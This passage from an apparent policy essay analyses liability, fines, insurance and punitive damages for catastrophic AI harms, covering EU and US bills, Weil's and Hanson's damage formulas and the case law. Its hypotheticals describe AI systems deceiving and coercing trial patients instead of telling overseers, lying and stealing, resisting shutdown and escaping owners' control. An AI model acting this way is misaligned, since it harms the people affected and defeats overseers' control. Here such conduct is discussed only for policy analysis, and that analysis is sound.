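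But the directive leaves out many of the losses that a large cyberattack would cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. They can't claim for property or data that they use only for work. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination. If event A were a two-day failure of payment systems that cost businesses $2 billion in sales, those businesses would have no claim under the directive.

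The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to recover some of these losses under each country's own fault-based law. Courts could have presumed that a company's breach of a duty caused the AI system's harmful output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants whom the product directive doesn't cover therefore depend on national laws, which differ on fault and proof.

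### Fines payable to the state

Fines avoid some of these problems of proof, because a regulator can impose them before anyone is hurt. California's SB 1047 would have combined fines with a legal duty to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

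The laws that states have passed since then demand less, mostly requiring large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as closely aligned with those of California and New York, except that it also requires an annual audit by an outside firm. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would bring state frontier safety laws, including these three, under federal control.

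| Law or bill | Developers with the main duties | Who enforces it | What they owe | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | State attorney general | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
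| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | State attorney general and emergency agency | Fines to the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with some duties only for the largest | US Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the June draft | In a House committee |

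None of the three state laws gives catastrophe victims a new right to sue, and the fines are very small compared with the potential losses. In the worked example, the developer's expected damages from event B are $100 million a year, which still gives it too little reason to take care. A $1 million fine would add only 1% to that, so it would hardly affect a decision about a safety measure costing $200 million a year. These laws can get a developer to publish a plan, but such small fines do little to make the plan a good one.

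They could have a larger effect through private lawsuits. If a developer promises in a published plan to test for a danger and then skips the test, victims can use the plan as evidence of negligence. Audits and incident reports could help them show what the developer knew. This evidence would exist before anyone sued, so victims would depend less on obtaining the developer's files.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. An earlier draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from specified causes (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Events A and B could both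 be large enough to qualify, but a 1% or 0.1% annual chance probably wouldn't count as "imminent".

### The Illinois bill to shield developers

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would have reduced AI developers' liability for mass casualties. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a shift from mainly opposing restrictive bills to promoting an unusually permissive one.

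Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would exempt the developer of a frontier model from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it.

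These conditions are easy to meet. The protocol only has to summarize matters such as testing and security at a high level, and the bill sets no standard for how good the tests must be. The protocol has to say whether the developer will use outside assessors, but the developer could say it won't. It also has to describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the shield only requires the developer to follow the protocol before release. A developer that promised to monitor its model and then didn't could keep the shield unless its failure was reckless.

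A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or by giving a US agency access to its models for evaluation. The agency would not have to conclude that a model was safe.

Under the $1 billion threshold, a developer can owe less for causing more damage. Suppose a developer carelessly, but not recklessly, releases an agent that breaks into computer systems and does $900 million in property damage. The developer owes $900 million if the victims can prove their case. If the agent does $2 billion in damage, as in event A, the developer owes nothing, so once losses approach $1 billion, the developer has a financial reason to let them grow.

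The word "recklessly" also matters, because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that discovered a danger and released the model anyway could therefore lose the shield, while one that never looked for the danger might keep it. Negligence law already makes it risky for companies to write down what they find. This bill would reduce that risk for most documents but not for the most important ones.

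Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, who told Wired that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll doesn't directly measure opposition to SB 3444, because the question he described was about a general exemption and the bill offers a conditional one. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after several extended deadlines. A rival Illinois bill, SB 3502, would have created product liability claims against AI developers.

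### Federal override of state law

Congress could override a state law that widened liability. The technology industry has long wanted one national set of rules, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

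The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That wording does not clearly cover ordinary tort claims, because a victim who sued a developer for leaving out a safeguard would rely on an existing duty outside those areas.

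A claim that the developer failed to test its model or warn people of a danger would be closer to those three areas, and a developer could argue that the Act blocked it. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), holding that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for approved medical devices also blocked an injured patient's negligence and strict liability claims. The two laws are worded differently, so the case doesn't settle the question. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating plainly that tort claims survive. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes a June letter in which 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would "weaponize" a similar federal provision to strike down state measures in court.

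In November, Trahan proposed changing the clause so that it would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, which should help Trahan's version. But Trump can veto it, and he has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

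Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which would require testing, public reports and outside evaluation. It would also let the government block a model over an imminent, foreseeable threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Only the Commerce Department could seek such an order, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws that cover the same subjects as Section 9(b), according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Neither account describes a new right for victims to sue.

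Uniform rules would have benefits. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting definitions and duties are especially expensive for small companies and could lead some services to leave certain states. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. This estimate is weak evidence because it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

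Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, replies that states have acted because Congress has not. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he accepts that catastrophic risks are a federal matter but objects to freezing state laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. A single national rule could make developers strictly liable as easily as it could shield them, so the benefits of uniformity are not a reason to choose a shield.

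### Whether a shield could be worth its cost

A better argument for liability shields is that they encourage investment. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) acknowledge that many people credit it with making the modern internet possible. But they consider it a mistake that lawmakers should not repeat for AI, because it also let platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. They add that the law is generally thought not to cover what companies' own AI models produce.

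A liability shield works like a subsidy that is larger for riskier activities. In the worked example, it would be worth $120 million a year to the developer, the amount it expects to pay for events A and B together. A rival with half the risk would gain only $60 million. If a legislature wants more investment in AI, grants of the same total value would encourage it without giving the largest share to the riskiest company.

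The strongest case for a shield is that a developer might do something valuable to earn it. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims of personal injury and property damage if a private standards body had certified their models. Suppose a certifier required precautions that cost $100 million a year and halved the chances of both A and B. Without a shield, the precautions would save the developer $60 million a year in expected damages, so it would decline them. If certification removed all its liability, the developer would save $120 million a year and accept them.

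Victims would then receive no compensation, but they would be better off on average. They bear $900 million of the $1.02 billion in expected annual harm before certification, and all of the remaining $510 million afterwards. The shield works here for the same reason negligence did earlier, because a company has more reason to take a precaution if it can escape liability completely than if it would go bankrupt anyway.

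The effect of a waiver depends on what the certifier requires. If it requires only paperwork, the risks don't fall and victims bear the full $1.02 billion. SB 3444 comes close to this, since it would waive liability without requiring any particular precaution. A private certifier that developers choose and pay could also lower its standards to attract business. A certified developer gains no further protection in court by doing more than the certifier requires.

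A legislature that knows which precautions to demand could more simply require them by law and leave liability unchanged. The developer in the example would still spend $100 million a year, and the total expected harm would still fall to $510 million. But the developer would expect to pay $60 million of it, so victims would bear $450 million instead of the $510 million they would bear under a shield. The developer would also still have a reason to look for further ways to prevent event A. A shield therefore makes most sense where lawmakers can persuade developers to accept outside standards but can't pass a law that compels them to.

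## Estimating the expected cost of a catastrophe

The worked example assumes how likely each event is and how much harm it would do. Anyone who wanted to charge a real developer for its risks would have to estimate both. This is manageable for event A, because insurers have records of cyberattacks and other accidents that cost billions of dollars. Nothing like event C has ever happened, so its probability has to come largely from expert judgement. Most of the loss would be human lives, which have no market price.

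### What a life is worth

Economists usually price risks to life using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount a group would pay to prevent one death among them when nobody knows whose it would be. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use values of about $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and doesn't mean anyone would accept certain death for $10 million.

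At $10 million for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people, event C would be a loss of $80 quadrillion ($80,000 trillion). With a 0.01% chance each year, its expected cost would be $8 trillion a year, 80 times everything a court could take from the developer in the example.

Governments don't seem to value preventing extinction this highly. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at American spending on asteroid defence, including a successful 2022 test of changing an asteroid's path. She guesses that this work halved the yearly risk of an asteroid destroying the United States or a large part of it, from about 2.4 in a million. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average for at most $3 billion, or about $750,000 per life. At that value, event C would have an expected cost of $600 billion a year.

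Chevalier's figure is probably too low. About two fifths of the risk she counts comes from asteroids big enough to destroy a city, and she treats each such impact as if it would kill every American. Leaving these asteroids out would raise the figure to about $1.2 million. Low spending also doesn't prove that people care little about extinction. She notes that most Americans support asteroid defence, but the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and countries can leave the work to others because everyone benefits from it. Neither explanation for low spending is a good reason to charge a developer less.

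Both values leave out everyone who would have been born later. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think governments should not base their policy on those people's lives. If the loss of all possible future generations counted in full, a government would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing.

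### How likely experts think it is

Shulman and Thornley list several ways to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, such as studying near misses, extrapolating from smaller events and following trends in technology. For AI, they mainly rely on other people's published estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives 10% over a century. Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at over 10% by 2070. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 at only 0.38%.

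The table converts these estimates into yearly rates, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. The second assumption overstates the cost implied by Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates, because an existential catastrophe could also be a permanent collapse that some people survive.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Expected annual cost at $10 million per life | At $750,000 per life |
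|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.005% | $4 trillion | $300 billion |
| Event C | 0.01% | $8 trillion | $600 billion |
| Ord | 0.1% | $80 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Carlsmith | Over 0.2% | Over $160 trillion | Over $12 trillion |

The largest cost is more than 500 times the smallest and exceeds the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion. Some individual experts give far lower probabilities than any of these. Estimates also vary widely for older technologies. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 0.02% to 0.5% for the yearly chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia arising from something like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

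A survey published in 2024 asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about the risk of extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari lists several biases that could affect such answers, including overconfidence and the wording of the question. He also quotes critics who object that people worried about extinction funded and phrased the survey. Shulman and Thornley mention that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording was slightly different.

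All of these AI estimates date from before 2025. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the same people might give quite different answers now.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the probability of extinction and the value of a life to calculate how much a country should spend on making AI safer. He assumes that extinction could happen only at the end of a dangerous period, and that spending during that period makes it less likely.

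| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending (δ) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's national output would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Length of the dangerous period in years (T) | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |

A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones reduces this to about 120, mainly because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left by the time the danger arrives. Call this number V. The share of national output to spend each year, s, is then roughly

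s ≈ φ × δ × V − 1/(ξ × T)

The first part is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, which is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's output. The second part adjusts for how well the spending works and subtracts 20 percentage points, leaving 40% of a year's output.

This shortcut is only accurate when s is small. The full solution is the value of s at which

e^(αs) = α × φ × δ × V × (1 − s)²

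where α is −T × ln(1 − ξ), or about 6.9 in the baseline. The left side rises with spending because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side falls because people have less left to live on, so each further sacrifice hurts more. The two sides meet when s is 15.8%. Spending that much every year for ten years would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

The 15.8% baseline gives no weight to future generations. Jones gets results from 5.9% to 23.2% when he changes one input at a time. If he counts one future generation the size of today's population, and values each of its members at twice as much as an average American alive now, the baseline rises to 29.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The average result was 8.1% without future generations and 18.4% with one. In a third of the simulations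 without future generations, the best amount to spend was nothing.

Jones has used much lower figures in public. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion a year. In slides with the same title as his paper, Jones calls $100 billion "straightforward to justify". These figures are better read as cautious minimums than as the model's central result.

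A large expected cost does not always justify large spending in this model. Event C has about a 0.1% chance of happening over ten years. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the model's optimal spending on a risk that small is zero, even though the expected cost is $8 trillion a year at $10 million per life. The reason is that Jones assumes spending a whole year's output would remove only a quarter of the risk. Counting one future generation would be enough to make some spending worthwhile.

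A developer might know of much cheaper precautions. A $200 million measure that halved the chance of event C would easily be worth buying at either value per life.

### Paying people before the catastrophe

Ordinary liability insurance against the end of the world would cost almost nothing, because the insurer would never have to pay a claim. Some writers on AI risk have therefore argued for "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay everyone they endanger before any catastrophe occurs. In their view, a company that wants to risk people's lives for profit should have to buy their permission, and should stop if it can't afford to. They don't think existing institutions could run such a scheme, but they use the argument to show that developers are taking something without paying for it.

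One rough calculation uses the superforecasters' probability estimate of 0.38%. It values the world at 20 years of output, or about $2 quadrillion, which makes the expected loss about $7.6 trillion. Dividing this into 77 equal yearly payments up to 2100 gives about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. But this valuation is only about $250,000 per person. At $10 million per life, the yearly payment would be around $4 trillion. If all the danger came in the next ten years, and developers had to pay within that time, the original $100 billion a year would become $760 billion.

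Critics reply that the same method gives absurd bills for tiny probabilities. For example, someone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world by 2100 would owe about $1 million a year. But a 1 in 25 million chance of killing 8 billion people means 320 deaths on average, so this bill is very low compared with what governments normally pay to save lives. The main problem is that nobody can tell whether a research project's chance of destroying the world is 1 in 25 million or 1 in 25 billion, so the bill would depend almost entirely on who made the estimate.

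Other objections are harder to answer. Some people would refuse any amount of money, so a scheme that required everyone's consent would be a ban. A developer might also offer to pay out of its future success, for example by promising humanity 91% of the gains from advanced AI instead of 90%. The extra share could be worth far more than $100 billion a year on paper, but promising it would cost the developer nothing now and leave the risk unchanged. And a charge based only on the danger could stop a project that was much more likely to do enormous good than to cause a catastrophe.

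### How well insurers have priced rare disasters

Insurers have more practice than anyone else at pricing rare disasters, and they lose money if they charge too little. Trout examines their record in four areas and finds that they have done well with dangers they recognised but very badly with those they had not thought of.

Nuclear power is the strongest example in favor of insurers' estimates. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums for American plants that insurers were allowing for serious reactor damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of accidents showed that the insurers had been closer. Their estimate may have reflected caution more than insight, since premiums include a margin for profit and uncertainty, but the official estimate was still far too optimistic.

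Cyber insurers have made steady profits. Even in 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, claims came to only 32% of cyber insurers' premiums. But their policies exclude or limit many of the worst losses, and a few profitable years are weak evidence about very rare events. An insurer that charged nothing to cover a disaster expected once in 250 years would still have a 96% chance of seeing no such disaster in a decade.

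Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled against many that believed their policies excluded pandemics. Terrorism was a complete surprise to American insurers, which typically covered it at no extra charge until the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare airport then paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

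Trout points out that governments and other businesses missed the same dangers. Insurers could probably price AI-assisted cyberattacks reasonably well, because they already know about them, but they would do much worse with a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. They also have a financial reason to estimate losses accurately only up to the most they have agreed to pay, so they have no financial reason to estimate event C accurately.

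### Who should set the charge

Almost everyone who knows enough to estimate the risk has a reason to overstate or understate it. Developers would pay less if the estimate were low. Campaigners want the public to take the risk seriously, insurers may undercharge to win customers, and governments want their own countries to lead in AI.

It would help if people lost money when their estimates were wrong. Bets can do this for event A, but someone who bets on extinction can never collect. That person could instead take money now and repay it with extra interest if the world survives. But for a 0.38% chance of extinction, the fair extra repayment on $100 would be only 38 cents, which lenders would hardly notice beside ordinary interest and the risk of default.

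An official body would probably have to choose the number for event C. It should at least be separate from the agencies that promote AI, publish its reasoning and revise its estimate regularly.

An estimate of expected harm can be useful without being very accurate. The $200 million measure that would halve the chance of event B would save the developer only $50 million a year. If a government also charged the developer for the $900 million a year of expected harm that others bear, and halved that charge for adopting the measure, the developer would save $500 million a year and adopt it. Even if the government estimated that harm at only $300 million, a third of the true figure, the measure would still pay for itself. But an estimate ten times too high could lead the developer to spend billions on a measure worth $500 million, or to give up a useful system.

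Charging the full expected cost of event C would put the developer out of business under either value per life. A much smaller charge could still give it a reason to reduce the danger, which liability law currently does not. If the developer paid $1 billion a year for this risk, and halving the danger would halve the charge, it would have a reason to spend up to $500 million a year on doing so.

The government would still have to judge whether a precaution halved the danger. If it couldn't, it might have to base the charge on something easier to measure, such as the size of the company's operations. Trout thinks such crude pricing can still discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity, even if it doesn't make them more careful. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the money on safety research. This tax wouldn't require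 an estimate of the chance of extinction, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with the same number of chips.

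## Charging for the catastrophe after a near miss

Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of catastrophe after smaller accidents. In the worked example, victims of event C could never sue, and victims of event B could collect only a tenth of their losses. But the same developer might first cause an accident it could pay for. If that accident could easily have been a catastrophe, Weil would have the developer compensate the victims and pay punitive damages for the larger harm it had risked.

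Those damages would stand in for compensation that victims could never in practice collect, because the harm exceeds all the available money or no working court survives it. Weil calls the risk of such uncollectable harm "uninsurable".

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. When the system can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining instead of telling its overseers, and some patients fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but whoever deployed the system presumably thought it was safe, and couldn't have been sure that a failure would do so little harm. If training and deploying the system created a one in a million chance of human extinction, Weil would charge a millionth of the cost of extinction, spread across all the patients' cases.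 At $10 million per life, the total is $80 billion.

### Weil's calculation

A patient's share of the punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

The values in the table are invented, apart from N, which is the $80 billion above.

| Term | Meaning | Value for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected uncollectable harm from the developer's conduct | $80 billion |
| CP | This patient's compensation | $1 million |
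| CT | Total expected harm that courts can compensate | $200 million |
| EP | How far precautions against this patient's injury would also reduce the uncollectable risk | 0.5 |
| EA | The average of that figure across all the compensable harm | 0.25 |

This patient suffered 1/200 of the compensable harm, and the injury is twice as closely connected to the catastrophic risk as the average injury. The award is therefore $80 billion ÷ 200 × 2, or $800 million.

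EP and EA are elasticities. If precautions that halved the patient's expected harm would also halve the uncollectable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Suppose the system had also injured some patients by miscalculating their doses. Those patients would receive much smaller punitive awards than the ones it tricked into joining, because correcting its arithmetic would do little to reduce its tendency to deceive people.

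The elasticities only divide N among the victims. If every injury had a weak connection to the catastrophic risk, EA would be low too, and the developer would still owe all of N. A precaution that only made the injuries less severe would therefore reduce the compensation but not the punitive damages. Weil wants this result because it means the developer can reduce its punitive damages only by reducing the catastrophic risk. The exception, as he acknowledges, is that a developer would pay nothing if it eliminated all compensable harm, however dangerous its system remained.

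N is much harder to estimate than compensation. Weil suggests starting with tests of the model by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. For each route to catastrophe they identify, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system could have taken it, and the chance that it would have if it could. The expected harm from these routes would add up to a minimum for N, since evaluators are bound to miss some. They could also look for more general warning signs, such as resistance to being shut down.

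The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have when training or releasing the system. It could not raise the estimate just because an accident happened, since the developer did not know that one would. Weil adds in his AXRP interview that the way a system failed can still be evidence of what its developer knew or should have known.

### What event A would have to cost

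Event B leaves $900 million a year of expected harm that the developer would never pay for. Event A happens once a century on average, so to recover that amount through event A, a court would have to charge for a hundred years at once, or $90 billion in punitive damages. This is 45 times the $2 billion in compensation, and together they would take $92 billion of the developer's $100 billion.

The calculation assumes that A is the only near miss, A and B come from the same underlying danger, every victim wins, and the court knows the probability of both events. It also leaves out event C and counts only the part of B that the developer could not pay. In his paper, Weil treated harm of up to $1 trillion as insurable, which would exclude event B altogether. In the interview, he preferred to start from a much lower threshold and let developers prove they could insure against more.

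On these assumptions, the developer has the right incentives because it expects to pay for the full expected harm from A and B: $20 million a year in compensation for A, $100 million for B and $900 million in punitive damages. The $200 million measure that halves the chance of B would now save it $500 million a year, because the punitive award after event A would fall from $90 billion to $45 billion. The measure that shrinks B to $200 billion, which previously saved the developer nothing, would save it $800 million a year.

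There is very little room for error, though. If event A came once in 200 years instead of once a century, the award would have to be $180 billion, but the developer could pay only $98 billion after compensating the victims, so the judgment-proof problem would affect the punitive damages as well. For event C, the award would have to be $800 trillion at $10 million per life. After any event A, a court that tried to include C would take everything the developer had, so halving the chance of C would save the developer nothing.

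The $90 billion also depends on how the court measures CT. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. The two are similar if an accident is almost certain to happen before the system does anything worse. They are very different in the worked example, where the expected harm from A is $20 million a year but the actual harm, when it occurs, is $2 billion. A court that used the actual harm and one year's risk would award $900 million in punitive damages. The developer would pay that once a century, or $9 million a year on average, a hundredth of what it should pay.

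### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. The scenario requires many specific things to go wrong together, so he expects many near misses for every catastrophe. He would make owners of AI systems strictly liable for certain harms, require them to prove that they could pay, and set damages at

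D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total that the owner owes and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier above one, both of which lawmakers would choose. N has a different meaning from the N in Weil's formula. It is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
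- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

Hanson doesn't suggest values for M and F. Suppose M is $1 million and F is 3. An AI agent that manages a company's accounts lies to its supervisors and steals $4 million from a supplier. It meets four conditions, because it is an agent, does a wide range of tasks, deceived people and stole. The damages are ($1 million + $4 million) × 3⁴, or $405 million. If the jury decides that the company also monitored the agent negligently, that is a fifth condition, and the damages rise to about $1.2 billion.

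This sensitivity is the formula's main weakness. With the same M and F, event A would cost the developer about $54 billion if three conditions applied and $162 billion if four did. The correct total is $92 billion. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it gives every condition equal weight and that many conditions are matters of degree. A system can be partly self-improving, for instance, so juries would still have a lot of discretion.

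Hanson's list also describes systems that escape control, so a chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon might meet only one or two of the conditions. Weil would include misuse in his estimate of the uncollectable harm. Under Hanson's formula, a developer can't reduce its bill by making a catastrophe less likely in a way the list leaves out.

Hanson's approach has two advantages. A jury can decide whether a system stole something much more easily than whether it had a one in a million chance of ending the world, and developers would know in advance which features would increase their damages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about AI than Hanson, said he could imagine the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Weil would welcome a formula that approximated his own and was easier to apply. He thinks judges are unlikely to impose one on juries, but a legislature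 could write it into a statute.

### Limits on punitive damages in the United States

American courts would not currently award anything like $90 billion on top of $2 billion. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. A developer that was strictly liable for event A but had taken reasonable care would owe no punitive damages. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes dropping the malice or recklessness requirement.

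The US Supreme Court has also limited the size of these awards under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man had bought a new car without knowing that BMW had repainted it. He won $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court halved. The Supreme Court found the remaining $2 million grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how badly the company had behaved, how the punitive damages compared with the actual or potential harm, and what fines the law set for similar conduct.

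*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the comparison between punitive damages and harm much stricter. A customer had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from an insurer that handled a claim in bad faith. The Court rejected the punitive award and said that few such awards significantly above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. It added that when the compensation is substantial, the limit on punitive damages might be an equal amount.

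| Punitive damages as a multiple of compensation | Award after event A | Expected annual cost to the developer | Share of B's unpaid cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | $90 billion | $900 million | All |
| 9 | $18 billion | $180 million | A fifth |
| 1 | $2 billion | $20 million | About 2% |

Capping punitive damages at nine times compensation would do even less good than the table suggests. The developer would owe $18 billion in punitive damages after event A whether or not it had halved the chance of B, because the uncapped award would exceed that amount either way. The $200 million measure would again save it only $50 million a year. The award would give the developer more reason to prevent event A, but no more reason to take precautions that work only against B.

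A smoker's widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages from Philip Morris. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. The jury can consider the danger to other people only to decide how badly the company behaved. This is a serious problem for Weil, since nearly everyone event B or C would hurt is outside the lawsuit over event A, and none of them has been hurt yet.

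The Court does let punitive damages reflect, to some extent, harm that could have happened but didn't. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of $10 million on compensation of $19,000, partly because the defendant's fraudulent scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Williams* the Court explained that it meant potential harm to the plaintiff. The victims of event A could perhaps argue that event B would have hurt them too, but their share of that risk would be a tiny part of the $90 billion.

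Weil accepts that courts probably won't make these changes on their own. He relies on an argument by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes liability. If only one victim in four sues, each successful claim should cost the injurer four times the harm. Courts had not adopted this idea after decades, and Weil notes that many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval. On that view, it can seem wrong to punish a company that has done nothing outrageous.

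Weil proposes that state legislatures remove the malice or recklessness requirement. He thinks a statute might also satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern that companies need fair notice of what they could owe. This seems right for *Gore*. A statute that published a scale of penalties would also help when courts compare punitive damages to legal fines, because they would otherwise use sums like California's maximum of $1 million per violation. But notice doesn't resolve the problem under *Williams*, because a company that knows in advance it will pay for harm to people outside the lawsuit can still object that the Constitution forbids it.

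A legislature might do better to define the payment as a charge for creating risk, owed to the state after a near miss, and leave victims' lawsuits unchanged. The developer could then challenge the charge under the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. The state would have to show that the charge was roughly proportionate to the risk, which would require the same estimate of N.

Sending the money to the state would also prevent a few victims from receiving enormous windfalls. Weil suggests putting part of each punitive award into an AI safety fund, and a note Hanson added in 2024 appears to favour spreading most of the extra money widely. But victims have to bring the lawsuits, so they need to keep enough of the award to make an expensive case worthwhile.

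### Catastrophes without a warning

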